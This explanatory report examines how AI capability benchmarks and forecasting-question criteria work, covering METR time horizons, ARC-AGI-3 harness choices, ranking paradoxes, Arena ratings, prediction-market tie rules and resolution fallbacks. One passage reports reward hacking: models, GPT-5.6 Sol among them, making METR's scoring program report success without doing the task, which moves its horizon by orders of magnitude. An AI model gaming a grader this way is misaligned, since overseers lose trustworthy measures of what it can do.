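In January 2026 METR replaced its original suite of tasks with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026). The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but this made a relatively small difference.

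GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose by only 11%, from 289 to 320 minutes. The horizon of a GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell by 57%. The models stayed in the same order, so someone could in principle convert old horizons to new ones, but not by multiplying them all by the same number.

With the new tasks, the estimated doubling time for models released since 2024 also fell, from 109 days to 89, which raises growth over a year from tenfold to about seventeenfold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and accepts a small change in what the scale measures in exchange for a better suite. Replacing the tasks shifted both the level of the scale and the trend, whereas replacing the people who set the times would mostly shift the level.

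In March METR corrected a mistake in its statistics. Its program had penalized steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. A shallow curve falls slowly as tasks get longer, so for the strongest models it crossed 50% at too long a task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, although the tasks, the human times and the models' results stayed the same.

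Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 14.5 hours before the correction, according to the news site Aigazine, and 11 hours 59 minutes after it. A question about whether any model would reach 12 hours would have resolved "yes" in February, but by late March the same model was one minute short. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes in January, then fell back to about 4.9 hours in October, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

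### Where the scale runs out

The upper part of the scale in Time Horizon 1.1 depends more on estimates than on measured human performance. Of the 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, METR had measured human times for only 5 and used estimates for the other 26. By its own analysis, about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of four. There are also few very long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 take people 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30.

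METR (2026) called the suite nearly saturated in a February progress report. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It also warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

When a model fails few of the longest tasks, one more success can move its horizon a long way. Suppose that a model's slope is 0.6, that the five longest tasks all take 16 hours, and that only those tasks determine its horizon. The formula gives a horizon of 31 hours if the model solves three of them and 161 hours if it solves four. METR's real estimates use all the tasks, which makes the change smaller, but it can still be large.

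Easy tasks can distort the result too. METR recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded every time on tasks under 15 minutes. This hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon was 9 hours instead of 12. The real model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made its curve shallower, so the curve crossed 50% at a longer task length. Removing the tasks that METR has made public had a larger effect. It lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done so well on the five RE-Bench tasks among them.

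A model may also cheat by making the scoring program report a success without doing the task. METR's staff review suspicious runs before deciding how to score them. GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how they scored the cheating. At a doubling time of four months, the lowest and highest figures are about a year and a half of progress apart. For a forecasting question about this model's horizon, a rule for scoring cheating is more important than a precise threshold.

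Other suites timed against people have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT). Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the paper's 37 benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 did so on 4, and the researchers concluded that they needed longer tasks.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.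 Tasks like these are closer to real research, but a program can't mark them, so the scale now depends on the judgement of METR's staff as well as on the time people take.

### A forecast of the 80% horizon

The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and skilled forecasters how long the best 80% horizon would be at the end of 2026. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. By May the best model had reached 3 hours 6 minutes, which was 18 minutes short of the forecast with seven months left.

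The experts expected the horizon to slightly more than double over the whole period, but it had already doubled by spring, so they probably underestimated progress. However, the value for May comes from Time Horizon 1.1 with the March correction, METR's current version at the time. The outcome could depend on whether the resolver keeps using that version or follows METR's page to a newer one.

A change of statistical method could also settle the question. METR found that reasonable alternative curves raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%, and a 10% increase would take 3 hours 6 minutes past 3.4 hours. The criteria should therefore name the suite and the curve as well as the percentage. The 80% horizon still has one advantage over the 50% horizon for a question about 2026. Three hours is well within the range METR's tasks cover, while the best 50% horizons were already at its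 edge.

### Horizons on real work

METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Figures from inside AI companies suggest how much ordinary work can differ from the tasks in METR's suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) succeed on the company's own research tasks, grouped by how long each task would take a person.

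| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula can convert these percentages into horizons if we assign each group a single length near its middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours). The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, while the 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes. These estimates are weak because each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. Still, both 50% horizons are much shorter than the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Mythos Preview.

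Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives similar 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Naam also projects the horizons on METR's scale from ECI scores, using the rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles every five ECI points. The projected horizons are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

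Some of that gap may come from the projection, since he is not comparing two measurements. Some may come from the choice of people, because a company's own researchers know their code and work faster than METR's contractors. But even if the researchers were ten times as fast, a factor of three or four would remain, and the most likely explanation is that the tasks differ. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Results also varied by task within OpenAI, where the agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

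The objection that the choice of people and tasks determines the result is thus largely right about the length of a horizon. A horizon of "four hours" applies to a particular suite and group of people, much as a score of 50% applies to a particular benchmark. The objection is weaker for comparisons between models on one suite, where the same human times apply to all of them, and for the growth rate, as long as the tasks stay the same. Naam argues that growth on real work is also much slower. The small rise in the 80% figures above fits that view, but a few months of data from one company can't settle the question.

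### Rating the demands of a task

Two four-hour tasks can differ greatly, so one remedy is to describe what each task requires instead of how long it takes. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, using 18 rubrics for different kinds of demand, such as types of reasoning and knowledge. Each rubric runs from level 0 to an open-ended "5+". A language model used the rubrics to rate each question from 63 existing tasks.

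Two questions that would each take a person an hour might get very different ratings. Finding a clause in a long contract could be rated level 4 for attention and level 1 for mathematics, while a short proof could be rated the reverse. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, just as its time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it has a 50% chance. Each model therefore gets a profile of abilities instead of a single number.

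The team tested 15 language models and used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly. These predictions were better than those of systems that worked directly from the question's text, especially for tasks and benchmarks left out of the predictor's training data. Predicting results on unseen tasks is a harder test than fitting a curve to known scores. The ratings may also offer a way to compare benchmarks that share no models. If the rubrics stay fixed, researchers can rate a new benchmark on the old scales before any model has taken it.

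The ratings also have to stay fixed. If researchers replace the language model that assigns them, a test question could move from level 3 to level 4 even though its wording hasn't changed, so a forecasting question would have to name the rater as well as the rubrics. Someone also had to decide what separates one level from the next, just as METR had to decide whom to time. An open-ended top level leaves room for better models in principle, but researchers still need tasks hard enough to show whether a model has reached it, and METR ran short of such tasks in 2026.

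## What makes a comparison between models fair

A common scale, whether in ECI points or hours of human work, helps only if the scores on it come from fair tests. Suppose that a forecasting question is about whether model X or model Y will lead on benchmark B on 31 December. Someone who calls the outcome unfair may have any of four demands in mind:

- Equal conditions: X and Y get the same tasks, the same tools and the same amount to spend.
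- No influence by contestants: neither developer helps to choose the test or decides which of its own results count.
- Independence from other entrants: the order of X and Y doesn't depend on whether someone also enters Z.
- Equal chance to be measured: if both models are out by the deadline, both can have a score by then.

These demands can conflict. Suppose the maintainers of B normally average five runs, which takes two weeks, and Y comes out on 27 December. If they insist on five runs, Y has no score when the question closes. If they accept a single run, Y has a score, but it was tested under different conditions from X, and one lucky run could put it first.

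### ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses

Even "equal conditions" can mean several things. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's results with two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, three of which are below.

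| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps their private reasoning from one request to the next and shortens long conversations so they can continue.

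The case for the Standard harness is that every company's model gets the same minimal interface. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. The case for the adapter is that it is closer to how people use the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every move. When OpenAI turned on the two settings it uses in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

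Using the same harness for every model therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. It puts a model that relies on its earlier reasoning at a disadvantage against one that takes good notes. But if each company may use whatever harness suits its model, those companies help to design the test. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the chip company Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. Opus 5 is Anthropic's model, so a harness from a model's own provider may be far from the best available.

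Requiring equal tools can also conflict with requiring equal spending. If a question had capped the cost of a run at $25,000, it would have excluded all six of Astra's runs on the Standard harness and none of the six on the adapter.

Either harness can support a fair comparison, as long as both models use the same kind. TNW later admitted that its launch coverage was among the many reports that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Mixing the harnesses makes the gap 92 points instead of 55. Sol would probably have scored well above 7.8% with its provider's settings, since they nearly tripled its score on the public games.

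The Standard harness is the safer choice for a question about which company has the strongest model, because outsiders can check that everyone used the same one. The adapter fits better for a question about what a customer could get a model to do by a certain date. In September 2026, the answer to "Has any model scored 90% on ARC-AGI-3?" depended on which of the two was used, so the criteria have to name the harness.

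### Fairness towards people

The eligibility rules in the AI 2026 survey, which AI Futures Project prepared with AI Digest, compare models with people instead of with each other. Manifold reproduces these rules in its market on the highest ECI score of 2026. Developers may use any tools or techniques that don't give a model a systematic unfair advantage over human test-takers. If people couldn't use the internet, for example, the model can't either. The resolver may also adjust or disqualify a score if the test's contents got into the training data and raised the score substantially.

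Another rule is human cost parity: the model may not use more computing than the wages of a person doing the same work to the same standard would buy. It needs a special calculation because the model and the person may solve different questions. The steps are as follows:

1. Estimate what it would cost to have people solve each question, and put the questions in order of cost.
2. If the model solved N% of the questions, add up the human costs of the cheapest N%.
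3. For each question the model didn't solve, add the highest cost within that cheapest N%.

Suppose a test has five questions that would cost $10, $20, $30, $100 and $500 in wages. A model that solves any three of them gets $10 + $20 + $30 = $60 from the second step, plus $30 for each of the two it failed, for a total budget of $120. A person who gave up on each unsolved question after spending $30 on it would cost the same. A model that solves four questions gets $160, plus $100 for the one it failed, for a total of $260. A run that cost $200 would therefore count if the model solved four questions, but not if it solved three.

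The budget doesn't depend on which questions the model solved. A model that solves the $500 question and the two cheapest still gets a budget of $120, so the rule can exclude a run that saved its owner a great deal of money. The rule is also hard to apply to the ECI, because the resolver would have to find out what a model spent on each benchmark, and if one score broke the rule, someone would have to re-estimate the index without that score.

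Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 would probably fail this rule. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. At those rates, the $18,817 spent on the run would have paid for more than 1,000 completed games, far more than the benchmark contains. Yet in the adapter's max run, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Whether it beat people depends on whether the criteria measure actions or money. The price of human effort isn't obvious either, since ARC Prize calculates that a tester's brain uses the equivalent of less than a tenth of a cent of electricity per game.

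The survey also restricts a technique called PASS@k, in which a model makes k attempts and an automatic grader picks out the best. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in five is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If it makes five independent attempts and a grader picks out any correct answer, its score rises to 83%, although the model is no better at the problem. The survey rejects this method wherever it would give the model an unfair advantage, such as when people taking the test can't have their answers graded before they choose one. A model may still make five attempts and choose one by its own judgement, because a person could do that too.

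### How a third model can change the order of two others

Model A scores 90 on one test and 40 on another, while model B scores 80 and 48. To combine tests with different ranges, someone might rescale each test so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and then add the results:

rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

With only A and B in the table, each is best on one test and worst on the other, so they tie at 1. Suppose we add a third model, either C, which scores 80 and 0, or D, which scores 0 and 40.

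| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Total if C enters | Total if D enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 1.83 | 1.00 |
| B | 80 | 48 | 1.00 | 1.89 |

C stretches the range of the second test to 0–48, which shrinks B's advantage there from 1 to 0.17. D shrinks A's advantage on the first test in the same way. C and D both finish last with a total of 0, but adding either one determines which model comes first. A company could therefore enter a weak model just to help its strong one.

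Fixing the ends of the range in advance can avoid the problem in this case. If the ends are 0 and 100 on both tests, A's total is 1.30 and B's is 1.28, whichever other models are included. But this method treats A's ten extra points on the first test as worth more than B's eight on the second, which is doubtful if the second test is much harder.

Rankings have a similar problem. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. A benchmark is "cardinal" if it averages scores and "ordinal" if it uses only each task's ranking of the models. Many ordinal benchmarks rank models by how often each one beats the others.

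In one example from the paper, three models compete on nine tasks. The first two models each win 10 of their 18 pairings and the third wins 7, so the first two tie. When a fourth model enters, the second model beats it on all nine tasks and the first beats it on only six. The second model now leads the first by 19 wins to 16, even though the original three models are still in the same order on every task. (The paper prints 17 instead of 16, which doesn't affect the result.)

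This follows from a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about elections. Applied to ordinal benchmarks, it shows that no method can satisfy all of these conditions:

- No single task dictates the result.
- If every task ranks X above Y, the final ranking does too.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the tasks order those two.
- The method works for every possible combination of rankings.

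Zhang and Hardt wanted to know how serious the problem is in practice, and whether it also affects averages, which Arrow's theorem doesn't cover. They measured a benchmark's diversity by how much the ranking of models differs from task to task, and its sensitivity by how far the final ranking could move after changes that shouldn't matter. They added weaker models to ordinal benchmarks, and made changes to cardinal ones such as replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. If half the answers on a yes/no test are random, a model that used to score s percent will score about 0.5s + 25 percent. The models keep their order on that test, but the gaps between them halve, so the test counts for less in the average.

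Across seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks, the more diverse ones were more sensitive to irrelevant changes. None achieved a better trade-off between diversity and sensitivity than a straight line between a benchmark that repeats one task and one that ranks models at random. Anyone who wants a broad measure of ability therefore has to accept some of this sensitivity. But the sensitivity measured is a worst case, because it comes from a search for the changes that would move the ranking most. Adding ordinary new models may move it much less.

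Adding a single ordinary model to a comparison can reverse the order of two others. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked models in each of MMLU's 57 subjects by their average place for accuracy, speed and length of answer. They found such a reversal in 44 subjects. In high school world history, the added model was Llama 2, an old Meta model that was less accurate than all 15 others. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude 3 Opus, but not GPT-3.5, down one place for speed. As a result, Claude 3 Opus fell from third to fifth overall.

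If a majority of the measures decides each pair of models separately, a third model can't affect the result for that pair. But the results can form a cycle, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. Cycles can't occur if the models can be placed in a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. The same researchers found that this condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined. A resolver could therefore check for the condition, but can't assume it holds.

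The choice of tests can affect a comparison as much as the choice of models. *BenchScope* (2026) took a leaderboard that averages six benchmarks and gave the benchmarks random weights 10,000 times. The leading model changed in 38% of the trials, and 23 models came first at least once. When the weights stayed close to equal, the leader still changed in 12% of trials. A company that could influence the weights or the list of tests would have a good chance of finding a version that ranked its own model first.

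### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Letting the public write the questions is one way to keep developers from choosing the test. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where anyone can enter a prompt and receive answers from two models. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains that the user votes for the better answer before learning the models' names.

A simple count of wins would reward models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for paired contests, which gives each model a rating such that

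chance that A beats B = σ(a − b),

where a and b are the two ratings and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI. On the scale that Arena publishes, a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of votes. Suppose that A beats C in 64% of votes, and C beats B in 64%. A is then 200 points above B, so the method predicts that A would beat B 76% of the time, even if the two have never met.

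In principle, the ratings of A and B shouldn't depend on which other models take part, because the method accounts for each opponent's strength. But this assumes that one number is enough to describe each model. If A is unusually good against a certain kind of opponent, and many models of that kind join, A's rating will rise compared with B's.

Voters may also prefer an answer for its looks. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, introduced style control. It added four features to the calculation: the length of the answer and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. The formula becomes

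chance that A beats B = σ(a − b + w × difference in style),

where the votes determine the weight w of each feature as well as the ratings. Say that A beats B in 60% of votes, a lead of about 70 points, but writes much longer answers. If the votes across all models show that such a difference in length is worth 50 points, A's lead with style control is only 20.

Adjusting for style can remove too much. If models that write longer answers also include more useful detail, the adjustment will attribute some of the benefit of that detail to length. A well-placed list may also make an answer better. A forecasting question about popularity should use the rating without style control, since it measures which answers people prefer. A question about ability should probably use the rating with style control, which estimates which answers people would prefer if they all looked alike.

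### The dispute over private testing

Arena's users write the prompts, but developers can still influence the results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million votes on 243 models and found that a few companies had been testing several versions of a model privately and publishing only the best. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in Arena, and the paper acknowledges this.

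Choosing the best of many versions can raise a score because one version is better or because it was lucky with the votes. To isolate the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 points and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily produce the 17-point gap. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

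LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* calculates that a company testing 50 versions of a model gains only about 11 points from luck after 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It adds that the testing policy was public and that any developer may enter as many versions as the site has room for. An accompanying note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation of much larger gains in *The Leaderboard Illusion* depends on an arbitrary assumption about how widely the versions' scores vary. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also gives inconsistent results for this simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

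Arena is probably right that luck is a small part of the advantage. Eleven points correspond to winning 51.6% of votes. That hardly matters to someone choosing a model, but it can decide a question about which model is first when the leaders are close.

Selecting better versions is harder to judge. LMArena thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the version that does best on Arena is also the best for other purposes and is the one customers get. Customers did not get the version of Llama 4 that Meta entered. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena acknowledged that this version was customized to appeal to human voters and that Meta should have made this clearer. Willison was also disappointed that Arena's first response to the paper did not address the incentive to enter dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best.

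Companies also receive the prompts that users send to their models, so a company with more models on the site receives more prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't show how much the model would have gained with human voters. That is a fair objection to the exact figure, but a model trained on a site's prompts would probably do at least somewhat better there.

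A forecaster who sees a published lead usually can't know how many versions the company tried. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many it could have tried before the lead stopped being statistically significant. With one try, a lead has to be about 1.6 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) to pass a common statistical test. With 27 tries, it may have to be 2.9 times. The threshold is lower if the versions are so alike that they get the same questions right and wrong, because near-copies give a company fewer independent chances to get lucky.

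When the method was applied to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on fixed tests, 391 of 394 leads of one model over the next failed, even without allowing for hidden tries. Arena's leads may be firmer or weaker. But if neighbouring models on a leaderboard are often this close, a question about which model is first will often have a definite answer that doesn't show the winner is better.

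### Getting a score before the deadline

Private testing helps fairness in one way, because a new model can have a rating almost as soon as it comes out. LMArena says it used to publish such a model's rating once the model had 2,000 votes, including votes from before its release. In its reply to the paper, LMArena said it planned to mark a heavily tested model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. A question could exclude provisional scores to limit the contestants' influence, but a model released in the last days of December might then miss the deadline.

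How long a model waits also depends on how often the site shows it to users. Singh and colleagues found that a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, and one from Reka, a small company, in up to 3.3%. If the site collected 10,000 votes a day, a model would need about 14 hours to reach 2,000 votes at the higher rate and about six days at the lower. LMArena shows the best models more often to give its users better answers. That is sensible for a website, but an unknown company has to release its model earlier to have the same chance of appearing in time.

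Sometimes a model is unavailable for testing for reasons unrelated to the benchmark. Anthropic had to suspend Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after announcing it, because of US export controls, and restored it on 1 July, according to SUN MEDIA's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). A leaderboard whose operators hadn't tested it by 12 June might have had no score for it at the end of the month.

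According to Manifold's copy of the rules for the AI 2026 survey, the resolver may include a model released in 2026 but evaluated after the year ends, as long as the delay gave it no unfair advantage. For instance, the harness should have been available in 2026. This rule is more useful for an index such as the ECI, which needs at least four benchmark results for each model, than for a single test that takes an afternoon. But the rule leaves forecasters unsure exactly when the question will end and which late results the resolver will accept.

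### How betting contracts choose a winner

Polymarket and Kalshi are websites where people trade contracts that pay out according to real events. Their contracts on the best AI model must settle even when the top models are too close to call, so each needs a rule for ties. Kalshi publishes its terms. Copies of Polymarket's rules appear on other sites, including Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December? (Style Control On)* and Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*.

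| Contract | What decides first place | What happens in a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, end of 2025 | Arena score, style control on | The company first in the alphabet wins |
| Polymarket, end of 2026 | Arena rank, style control off | The higher unrounded score wins, then the alphabet decides |
| Kalshi, earlier Arena contract | Arena rank on any day before the deadline | A tied company does not win |
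| Kalshi, coding | Coding average on LiveBench | Tied companies share the dollar |

Suppose that Google and OpenAI share first rank with a displayed score of 1,501, but Google's unrounded score is 1,500.6 and OpenAI's is 1,501.4. Under the 2025 rule, Google wins because G comes before O. Under the 2026 rule, OpenAI wins by 0.8 points, a difference that corresponds to winning 50.1% of votes. A gap that small is almost entirely noise, so the 2026 rule is hardly less arbitrary than alphabetical order, which has the advantage that forecasters know it in advance.

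Starting with rank also matters when two models share a rank but clearly differ in score, because the contract then uses the score to break the tie. Rank and score can conflict more seriously when one model has the higher score but the worse rank. Under the 2025 rule, the model with the higher score wins, while under the 2026 rule, the model with the better rank does.

The change in style control matters more than the new rule for ties. A company whose models write long, heavily formatted answers has a better chance under the 2026 contract than it would have had under the 2025 one. Anyone who compares the two contracts' prices to see how a company's prospects have changed is comparing two different measures. The same applies to short-term markets that also have style control off, such as Accrue's *Best AI model on May 8? (Style Control Off)*.

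Kalshi's *TOPAI*, the earlier contract on Arena, doesn't pay if a company's model is "tied with another LLM". Read literally, this includes another model from the same company, so a company could lose because two of its own models tied for first. On the other hand, a company needs to lead on only one day before the deadline, so a late release or a brief fault on the site has less effect on the result.

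Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL* uses LiveBench, a benchmark that regularly replaces its questions to limit memorization. The resolver checks the coding average at 10 a.m. New York time on the final day and ignores later revisions. If three companies tie, a "yes" contract on each pays 33 cents and a "no" contract pays 67. Polymarket's contract on the same average for the end of 2025, copied in Accrue's *Which company will have the best AI model for coding*, awarded a tie to the company whose name came first alphabetically. If Anthropic and OpenAI tied, a "yes" on OpenAI would be worth 50 cents under Kalshi's terms and nothing under Polymarket's.

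Kalshi's contract for the end of 2026 covers nine companies. If any other company comes first, all nine "yes" contracts pay nothing, as SUN MEDIA reports, and every "no" holder gets paid. In August 2026, a model from Abacus.AI, which isn't on Kalshi's list, was fifth with 82.47 points, against 85.99 for the leader, Claude Fable 5. Abacus.AI made it by further training Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that itself scored 81.45. A panel of eight forecasters gave an unlisted company a 9.5% chance of winning.

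At that probability, a full set of nine "yes" contracts is worth 90.5 cents on average. A trader who assumes that one of the nine must win, and buys the set for 95 cents, would lose 4.5 cents on average. Anyone who uses the prices as forecasts should also allow for the chance that none of the nine wins, and shouldn't scale the prices up to add to 100%.

Polymarket's May 2026 market avoids the gap with an "Other" option. It lists individual models and adds none after it opens, so a new model counts as "Other" even if the same company's other models are listed. The probabilities can then add up to 100%, but if "Other" wins, the outcome doesn't identify the company that made the best model.

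## Criteria that can be revised, and who revises them

A question's criteria are revisable if its author has allowed in advance for someone to change the measure, the source, the threshold or the ruling after forecasters have started to answer. The AI 2026 survey, for example, gives its resolver discretion over late results, leaked answers and scores whose meaning has changed. Kalshi and Polymarket leave less to decide at the end, because they try to set rules for settling every tie before trading begins.

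To judge how revisable a question is, a forecaster needs to know what may change, who decides, and by what rule. The clause "The organisers may update this question if necessary" specifies only who decides. A clause that specifies all three is "If the maintainers release a new version, the resolver converts the threshold with a straight line fitted to at least ten shared models."

| Form of revision | What may change | Who decides | By what test |
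|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback clause | The source or the measure | Nobody, once the stated event happens | Whether the event has happened |
| Duty to convert scores | The scores or the threshold | The resolver, using a stated method | Whether shared models agree |
| Named judge | Whatever the author allows | One person | A phrase such as "comparable" |
| Council | Whatever the author allows | Several people with relevant knowledge | Their best estimate |
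| Vote | The ruling on a disputed outcome | Anyone entitled to vote | A majority |
| Voiding | Whether there is any outcome | Usually the resolver | Often only that no answer seems fair |

The forms run roughly from least to most discretion. Voiding comes last because a resolver who can void questions freely can cancel any result. But a clause that automatically voids a question when a leaderboard closes leaves the resolver no discretion, and a vague fallback clause can leave more discretion than tight instructions leave a judge.

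### Two fallbacks for one leaderboard

Polymarket's contracts on Arena have different fallback clauses for the same source. If the leaderboard is down when a contract is due to settle, the contract stays open until the site returns. If the site has gone for good, the contract on which company has the best model at the end of 2026 settles by "another resolution source", according to Polymarket Explorer. The contract on whether any model will reach a given Arena score by the same date settles as "No", according to Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*

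The difference makes sense because a resolver can find another ranking of companies' models on many websites, but no other site uses Arena's points, so a score of 1,550 would mean nothing elsewhere.

Each clause has a drawback, though. "Another resolution source" doesn't name the source, and the choice could decide the winner. In early September 2026, a resolver who turned to the Intelligence Index would have found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 points, and would also have needed a tie rule. The "No" clause is definite, but it makes the contract's price depend on whether Arena closes as well as on how good models will be. Accrue lists the 1,550 contract at 26.5%, which would fit a 5% chance that Arena closes first and a 28% chance that a model reaches 1,550 if Arena stays open, since 0.95 × 0.28 ≈ 0.27.

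Neither clause defines when a closure counts as permanent. When Papers with Code closed and another site took over its name, a resolver could have classified this as a temporary closure, a permanent one or a new source.

### How derivatives replaced LIBOR

Financial markets dealt with a much larger version of this problem when LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, ended. LIBOR was an average of the interest rates at which large banks estimated they could borrow from one another. Banks and companies used it to set payments on trillions of dollars of derivatives, which are contracts whose payments depend on some other price or rate. The fallback in many of these contracts was to ask several banks for quotes. But LIBOR was in trouble because banks no longer lent to each other much in this way, so the fallback would probably have failed too.

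In 2020 the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, published a new fallback that parties could add to old contracts as well as new ones. It had three parts:

- A trigger: the regulator announces that LIBOR has ended, will end on a given date, or no longer represents its market.
- A successor: for contracts in dollars, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), compounded over the period of the payment.
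- A spread: a fixed amount added to SOFR, equal to the median difference between the two rates over the previous five years.

The spread is needed because SOFR is usually lower than LIBOR. SOFR is a rate for overnight loans backed by US government bonds, while LIBOR included some compensation for the risk that a bank would fail. For three-month dollar LIBOR, the spread was 0.26161 percentage points, so if compounded SOFR is 5%, the contract uses about 5.26%. Leaving out the spread on a $100 million contract would cost one side about $262,000 a year.

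The British regulator's announcement in March 2021 fixed the spread, and the main dollar rates ended in June 2023, so both sides knew the number more than two years before they needed it. Nobody had to decide which successor was fairest once everyone could see who would gain. Because the spread was a median, a few months of panic in the banking system couldn't move it much.

Question writers could copy the trigger and the named successor quite easily for a benchmark, but the spread is harder to copy because LIBOR and SOFR each had a value every working day, while two benchmarks may share only a handful of models. The difference between two benchmarks' scores can also vary by model. Astra lost 8 points and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 14 between the same two versions of the Intelligence Index.

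### The survey question on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The AI 2026 survey has a question on the highest score that any model will have on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at the end of the year. It combines a duty to follow the source, a power to convert, a named judge and an option to void. Manifold reproduces the criteria in its matching market, and they contain two instructions about changes to the index:

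- The update instruction: if Epoch AI revises its method, rescales the scores or changes the set of benchmarks, the resolver uses the latest official scores at the end of the year.
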